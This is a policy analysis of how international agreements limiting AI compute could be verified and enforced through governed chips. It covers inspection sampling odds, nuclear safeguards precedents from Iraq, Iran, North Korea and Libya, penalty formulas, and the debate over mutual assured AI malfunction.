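Gradual tampering does not help the owner much either. Suppose the owner alters 1,000 chips a month, and inspectors check 22 random chips at the end of each month. If the traces of tampering last, the inspectors have about an 89% chance of detecting it within four months and a 97% chance within five. A plant operator who removes plutonium a little at a time is more likely to escape detection, because measurement errors can hide small losses.

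### Testing chips at the factory

The same arithmetic applies to Aarne and Petrie's proposal to test one finished flexHEG device in 1,000. If an attacker slips 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of testing at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%.

The footnote describes this expression as the probability of sampling none of the compromised devices, which is about 37%, though it correctly gives 63% as the chance of catching the batch. Raising that chance to 90% would mean testing about one device in 435.

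The 63% figure also depends on the tests always recognising a compromised device. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance falls to 39%. Aarne and Petrie suggest imaging only some of the sampled chips in detail to save money. If inspectors imaged one in ten of the sampled chips, and only imaging could reveal the change, they would have less than a 10% chance of finding it.

Ansari worries more about a backdoor in every chip of a production run. Inspectors would then be certain to sample a compromised chip, but detection would depend on whether they could recognise the backdoor. If each test had an independent 1% chance of finding it, testing 100 chips would give a 63% chance of detection. But if every test overlooked the same feature, repeating it on more chips would not improve the odds.

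### The agency's record

Nuclear inspectors have often missed these goals in plants that handle material as powder or liquid. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, describe a fuel plant at Tokai, Japan, where 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994, much of it stuck inside equipment. After the discrepancy became public, the operator needed more than two years and $100 million to reduce it to below 10 kg, which was still more than a significant quantity. European inspectors, who use the same timeliness standard, did no better at Sellafield in Britain, where a leak of solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium went unnoticed for eight months.

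Scale is part of the problem. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to process used fuel containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1% equals 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Kuperman and colleagues report that the agency recognised it could not detect the loss of one significant quantity with 90–95% probability at such plants and adopted a weaker goal. They calculate that a large plant could lose up to 246 kg, enough for about 30 bombs, before the chance of detection reached 95%.

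None of these cases is a known diversion, and all of them involve material that inspectors have to measure. Chips come in whole numbers and can carry serial numbers, so inspectors can count them. The nearest equivalent to measurement error is the number of chips an owner may report as lost. If a country had 2 million governed chips and could report 0.1% of them as lost without penalty, it could hide 2,000 chips.

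According to FDD (2017), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, the IAEA's annual safeguards report no longer shows whether inspectors met their quantity and timeliness goals, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge the agency's performance. An inspectorate for chips could publish its results for each country, although a government with poor results might then object to further inspections.

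Iraq is a more serious warning. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, IAEA (1983) stated in a booklet that Iraq had been meeting its safeguards obligations and that the planned inspections would have been more than adequate to detect a diversion. That may have been true at that reactor, but after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb at sites it had never declared. Iraq had also begun a crash programme in 1990, interrupted by the war, to make a bomb from reactor fuel that the agency was inspecting about every six months.

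The discovery led the IAEA to look for undeclared activities across a whole country, and in 1997 it adopted a model protocol that gives inspectors wider access. For chips, the equivalent danger is a secret data centre. Sampling the example fleet cannot detect chips missing from the registry. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to split large training runs among many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, which would make secret sites harder to spot.

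Iran had declared some of its nuclear sites but concealed others, including an enrichment plant at Natanz that an opposition group revealed in 2002. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), the IAEA complained that it had often had to ask repeatedly for information about a more advanced centrifuge. By 2012 inspectors were visiting the declared enrichment plants about every two weeks. Kuperman and colleagues cite an estimate that Iran would then have needed at least two to four months at Natanz to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, so inspectors would probably have noticed in time. They also cite an estimate that 12 times as many centrifuges could cut the time to two weeks, and inspections would then have been too infrequent.

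The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's enrichment and gave inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency much more access. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran enriched uranium to 60% and removed many of the agency's cameras, but inspectors could still measure the stock. By June 2025 it had reached about 440 kg, containing some 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment sites that month, and inspectors lost access to them. The timeliness goal for this material is one month, but in November the agency reported that it had been unable to verify the stock since the attacks, and at the start of 2026 its inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites.

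Inspectors in Iran gave ample warning while they had access, but no sampling formula could replace that access once they lost it. A state that holds governed chips could also shut inspectors out. Its rivals would know at once that something was wrong, but not how many chips it had unlocked. They would still have to decide how to respond.

### How chips differ from plutonium

Plutonium taken in 1990 could still go into a bomb today, whereas a missing fleet of chips soon makes up only a small share of the world's fast-growing computing power. Inspectors concerned about an AI race could therefore reasonably concentrate on recent chips. But if the compute needed for a dangerous capability fell threefold a year, 10,000 chips that had been missing for two years could do work that would have taken 90,000 when they disappeared.

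AI chips are also vulnerable to a software break, which has no equivalent for nuclear material. A state that found a flaw in the licence software could unlock 100,000 chips in an afternoon and lock them again before an inspection. Every chip would have been altered, so f would be 1. But if the inspection could not detect the earlier unlocking, d would be zero, and so would the chance of detection, however many chips were examined. Inspectors would need records that the owner's software could not rewrite, such as readings from their own power meters. Power use can show that the chips were busy, though Ansari warns that it cannot by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

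Copying a model is even harder to detect with an inventory check. IAEA accounting can reveal a plutonium theft because the stolen material is missing from the inventory. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the inventory still balances. If inspectors discover the theft a week later, they cannot recover every copy, whereas stolen plutonium can in principle be found and seized.

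The owner could make theft easier to detect by keeping its most powerful model on fewer chips. If the model ran on only 1,000 of the 100,000 chips, inspectors could check 900 instead of 90,000 and have a 90% chance of finding the one altered chip. Inspectors would still probably arrive after the thief had copied the model, so protection against theft has to come mainly from chips that erase their keys when someone opens them.

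## Penalties and the incentive to keep an agreement

If inspectors discover a violation only after a government has trained or copied a model, other countries can punish the government but cannot undo the violation. Earlier discovery may also let them stop the violation, in which case a much smaller penalty is enough to deter it.

### How large a penalty has to be

Let V be what the unlocked chips are worth to a government, C the full cost of the attack, p the chance that other governments detect it, and S the loss the attacker expects if they do, allowing for the chance that nobody acts.

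If detection comes early enough for other governments to stop the training run, the attacker gets V only when it escapes detection. Its expected gain is (1 − p)V − C − pS, so the attack does not pay when

S > ((1 − p)V − C)/p.

If detection comes after the model is finished, the attacker keeps V either way. Its expected gain is V − C − pS, and the condition becomes

S > (V − C)/p.

Suppose a government values the example fleet of 100,000 governed chips at V = $50 billion, the attack costs $1 billion, and the chance of detection is 90%. To deter the attack, the penalty must exceed about $4.4 billion if detection is early and about $54 billion if it is late. If early detection requires any penalty, late detection raises it by exactly V, because the penalty must also offset the value the attacker has kept.

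| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if detection is early | Penalty needed if detection is late |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $195 billion | $245 billion |
| 50% | $48 billion | $98 billion |
| 90% | $4.4 billion | $54 billion |
| 98% | $0 | $50 billion |

Making the attack more expensive reduces the necessary penalty less than detecting it in time does. With late detection, raising the cost of the attack from $1 billion to $10 billion lowers the penalty only from $54 billion to $44 billion. The attack would have to cost $46 billion, or $460,000 a chip, to bring the penalty down to $4.4 billion. Timely detection has the same effect without any change to the chips.

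Other governments will not impose unlimited penalties, since most penalties also hurt whoever imposes them. Suppose the attacker expects a penalty of at most $30 billion. With a 90% chance of detection, late detection deters only governments that put V below $28 billion, while early detection deters those that put it below $280 billion. Increasing the chance of detection to 95% raises the first limit only to $29.5 billion but the second to $590 billion. A limited penalty after late detection therefore fails, as a limited cost to break does, because a government that wants the compute badly enough will pay both.

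Early detection lowers the necessary penalty this much only if somebody can take the prize away. A half-trained model may still be useful, and the attacker may have copied it. If a government caught early kept 30% of V, the necessary penalty would rise from $4.4 billion to $19.4 billion.

### A model of two rivals

Even without sanctions, a state that cheats may lose an agreement it values. An appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models this loss with two rival states that have agreed to limit AI development. Each can comply or secretly cheat. Once one discovers the other cheating, it abandons the limits too, and both race.

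The model sets the value of a working agreement, U(C), at 1. U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, so a U(W) of 2 means that victory is worth twice as much as the agreement. P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a destructive war or the loss of control over AI. P(W|D) is the chance that the first side to cheat wins, provided there is no catastrophe. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. Cheating is unattractive when

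U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

In the main example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 10%. Multiplying U(W) by the 90% chance of avoiding doom gives 1.35, so a state should cheat only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 1/1.35, or about 74%. Two equal rivals would each have a 50% chance in an open race, and quick detection would keep a cheater's chance close to 50%. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement could be stable under reasonable assumptions.

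The result is very sensitive to U(W). The authors estimate that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and other resources in proportion to their quantity. It would be near 1 for a state that cared little about anything beyond its present position, and they chose 1.5 as a compromise. The agreement fails if the cheater's chance of winning exceeds the threshold in the table.

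| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) = 10% | P(doom) = 30% | P(doom) = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% | Never fails |
| 2 | 56% | 71% | Never fails |
| 10 | 11% | 14% | 25% |

If U(W) is 2 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a head start that raised the cheater's chance of winning from 50% to 57% would break the agreement. If U(W) is 10, the agreement fails even if cheating brings no head start, unless the risk of catastrophe exceeds 80%.

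The appendix also contains an algebra mistake. Cheating is unattractive even to a state that is certain to win if U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is below 1, which means that

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W).

The appendix gives the condition as P(doom) > 1/U(W), which matches the correct condition only when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33% and the printed one is 67%, so the mistake makes agreements look less stable than they are. When U(W) is 10, the correct threshold is 90% and the printed one is 10%, so agreements look more stable than they are, which is far more dangerous. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, such an agreement would count as stable under the printed condition, but a state with an even chance of winning would expect 4 from cheating and 1 from complying. The mistake does not affect the 74% figure, which comes from the correct inequality.

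Sanctions can be added to the model as a further loss in the same units. Suppose a cheater has a 60% chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If U(W) is 2, cheating is worth 1.08, and a penalty worth 8% of the agreement's value would deter it. If U(W) is 10, cheating is worth 5.4, and the penalty would have to exceed four times the agreement's value.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge several simplifications in their model. States would probably rather lose to human rivals than be destroyed by AI, so defeat should count for more than 0. If it were worth 0.3, the threshold in the main example would fall from 74% to 68%. A state with a large lead could also slow down and use some of that lead to work on safety, which would make cheating more attractive than it is in the model. Cheating also comes in degrees, since a government might refuse one inspection, or study how to break its chips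 without doing so. They expect their main conclusions to hold in a more realistic model. The direction of each effect probably would hold, but whether a given agreement is stable depends on U(W), which nobody can measure.

P(doom) is nearly as uncertain. The paper cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median answer gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The paper uses 10% because a race without coordination should be more dangerous and because smaller catastrophes also count. But a government acts on its own estimate. If it trusted its engineers and put the risk at 1%, the threshold would be 67% at a U(W) of 1.5 and about 51% at 2.

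In a model by Philip Root of RAND, cooperation also depends on shared danger. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single encounter between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated encounters or the possibility of a first strike makes the situation less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse and loss of control.

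Persuading a leading country to sign an agreement may be harder than persuading it to stay in one. In the main flexHEG example, a country with an 80% chance of winning an open race would expect racing to be worth 1.08 times as much as an agreement, so it would refuse to sign. It would sign if it put the risk of catastrophe above 17%, or if its rival offered concessions worth more than 8% of the agreement's value.

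Governments can also fail to agree on inspections. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete ban on nuclear tests differed only in the number of on-site inspections allowed each year. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. That summer they signed a treaty that left underground tests legal.

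### Matching, sanctions and supply

The most believable threat is to match the violation, as both states do in the flexHEG model, because a government that discovers a rival racing ahead will want to catch up. An agreement based on verification alone would leave both sides free to race at once, and Aarne and Petrie point out that the danger of such a race might discourage cheating. But a government confident of winning will not see a race as much of a punishment, and the race would endanger everyone else too.

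Sanctions can be large enough, but they deter an attacker only if it expects them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, more than five times the $54 billion penalty in the example. Western leaders had threatened severe sanctions before the invasion, but Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said afterwards that nobody had predicted a freeze of the reserves.

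An agreement could solve that problem by naming the penalty in advance, or even by having each member deposit the money with a third party. With a deposit, the other governments would not need the political will to impose a penalty later. However, members would have to agree on who judged violations, and a government that feared a false accusation would be reluctant to leave $54 billion where its rivals might take it.

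Suppliers could also stop selling chips, spare parts and firmware updates to the violator. Suppose a country imports 500,000 AI chips a year and values each one at $20,000 more than it pays. A three-year cut-off would cost it $30 billion, which is more than enough to deter a violation if detection is early but too little if it is late. The violator could reduce the loss by smuggling chips or making its own. China has already held back imports of Nvidia H200s, so it may not see losing access to older American chips as much of a penalty.

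Aarne and Petrie observed in 2025 that no country had a complete domestic supply chain for leading chips. They suggest that governments might divide production so that no country or bloc could make the chips alone. Even the great powers would then be vulnerable to a cut-off. Each could also threaten a cut-off to coerce the others, and China's chip programme is meant to end that kind of dependence.

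Another weakness of cutting off supplies is that chips a state has already unlocked keep working. A large fine or a long embargo can raise S, but turning late detection into early detection requires somebody to interrupt the training run.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that states would sabotage a rival's bid for a monopoly on superintelligence. The attacks might begin with covert interference in training runs and escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes on data centres or power supplies. The paper argues that neither side would attempt a monopoly because each could stop the other. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

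Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to destroy a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) therefore argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM does not depend on identifying the saboteur, because the project fails whoever is responsible. They consider today's AI projects easy to disrupt because data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links.

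In terms of the penalty formulas, sabotage tries to remove V. If p is now the chance that rivals both detect the project and stop it in time, cheating does not pay when

p > (V − C)/(V + S).

With V at $50 billion, C at $1 billion and no further penalty, p has to exceed 98% to deter the state. If the attack also destroyed the example fleet, which has a market value of $4 billion, p would still have to exceed about 91%. The threat of sabotage alone therefore deters only when sabotage is almost certain to succeed. Critics at RAND made the same point, arguing that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try.

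Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to protect its data centres with money it could otherwise spend on research. If it ignored repeated warnings and small acts of sabotage, other governments would also learn how serious its intentions were. These benefits are real, but an attacker with a V of $50 billion could accept considerable delay and let other governments learn a good deal about its intentions.

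Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, doubts that the threat is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence first might also be able to block any attack. The objection is weaker when a violation involves one registered fleet in one known building. But the building would still be on the soil of a nuclear power, which might answer a missile strike with one of its own.

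Sabotage without missiles is less likely to start a war than a missile strike, but it often achieves less. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear programmes as precedents. The Stuxnet malware probably destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them within months. Reuters reported in 2015 that a similar American attack on North Korea had failed because the malware never reached its target machines. If sabotage delayed a three-month training run by a month, the state running it would keep most of the benefit.

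The saboteur also has to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that counting chips and data centres is a poor guide to progress because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 even though their intelligence agencies had been following Chinese AI for years. Arnold warns that the United States might attack China after misreading a stockpile of chips meant for an ordinary cloud service, or might miss a new method that put China decisively ahead. A government that feared a mistaken attack might strike first.

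Hendrycks and Khoja say the clearest reason to act would be "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who set out the conditions for deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), objects that recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years according to most projections. They add that deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity, noting that the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response.

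The start of recursion may be hard to identify in practice, because the human share of research could shrink a little each month. At Anthropic, AI was already speeding up research in 2026 while people still directed it. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, which would make a sudden strike harder to justify and less necessary.

Governed chips could provide a clearer threshold. Inspectors can count opened enclosures and missing chips, so governments could agree in advance that a total of 10,000 would justify disabling a data centre. This would avoid arguments over how capable a secret model was. The threshold would not cover research on ungoverned chips or a software flaw that leaves no trace, and a saboteur might damage enclosures to provoke an attack on their innocent owner.

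Several critics would rather make AI projects harder to sabotage. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that both disperse and harden their own facilities. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience, modelled on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They aim to avoid a disaster, whoever develops advanced AI first.

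Resilience can make an agreement on chips harder to enforce, because a data centre that can survive sabotage can also finish a prohibited training run after its owner has been caught. In the example, the necessary penalty then rises from $4.4 billion to $54 billion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, MAIM would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Remote licences are a less violent way to stop a run, but they do not work on chips that the attacker has already unlocked.

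### How governments have treated violators

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a great power may face little penalty for cheating on an agreement. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes how the programme grew after the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, until it employed roughly 60,000 people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States voiced its suspicions the following year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

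The convention allows a member to complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. No government filed a complaint. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. The American and British governments then complained privately to Mikhail Gorbachev. They were negotiating with him over nuclear weapons and the future of Germany, and they did not want to weaken him at home. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

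The "impromptu inspections" that Petrie and Aarne credit to the convention took place outside it, under a special arrangement that followed Pasechnik's defection. British and American experts first visited Soviet sites in January 1991, almost 16 years after the treaty took effect. By then p was close to 1, but S was close to 0. The United States did not respond to the violation by restarting its own biological weapons programme, which it had given up in 1969 because it saw little military use for the weapons.

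A government that discovered secret AI training would have a stronger reason to respond in kind, because it would expect the resulting model to be useful. But it might also have trade talks or another arms treaty to protect, as the British and Americans did in 1990, and a potential cheater could count on those concerns to discourage a response.

North Korea has suffered much heavier penalties and kept its weapons. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had produced more plutonium than it declared. Under a 1994 deal it froze its reactor in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. The deal collapsed after the United States accused the North in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and then tested a bomb in 2006. UN sanctions eventually banned most of its exports, and South Korea's central bank estimated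 that the North's economy shrank by 3.5% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018.

By then the penalty was too late to deny North Korea the bomb. The bomb also made further punishment less likely, since an invasion might now bring a nuclear attack on Seoul or Tokyo. The penalty also weakened in March 2024, when Russia, which was receiving North Korean ammunition, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. A state that trained a powerful model in secret might likewise use it to resist punishment, so the penalty S could be smallest when detection comes latest.

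Libya gave up earlier, and for more reasons than punishment. It had bought centrifuges and a bomb design from A. Q. Khan's network but had made little progress with them, so the programme had little value. Its government opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March 2003. That October, officials seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya, which provided evidence while the programme was still unfinished. Libya renounced the programme in December. It wanted relief from sanctions imposed mostly for terrorism, and received it over the next few years.

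Libya's later history may have made its disarmament hard to repeat. In 2011 NATO bombed Libyan government forces during an uprising, and rebels killed the country's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials said that disarmament had left Libya open to attack. Libya's example gives a government a reason to keep an unlocked fleet, or a model trained on one, rather than hand it over.

Punishing a government while it complies can lead it to stop complying, as happened with Iran. Sanctions sharply reduced Iran's oil exports from 2012 and helped to bring about the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States later left the deal and restored its sanctions, even though inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed those limits the following year.

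What deters cheating is the difference between the penalty a government expects if it cheats and the penalty it expects if it complies. If it thinks there is a chance f of suffering the same penalty while complying, the late-detection condition becomes

S > (V − C)/(p − f).

In the example, an f of 30% raises the penalty needed from $54 billion to about $82 billion. If f were as high as p, no penalty would deter cheating. False alarms have the same effect as bad faith, because an owner who expects to be accused anyway has less to lose by cheating.

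These cases make penalties look weaker than they are, because when a threat works there is no violation to record. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that American sanctions laws passed in the 1970s deterred many countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes. The countries that went ahead and were sanctioned mostly had few economic or military ties to the United States. South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on American protection, fit this argument.

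Such dependence might deter many owners of governed chips, but it restrains the United States and China less. Both have nuclear weapons, Security Council vetoes and economies so large that sanctions against them would seriously damage the countries imposing them.
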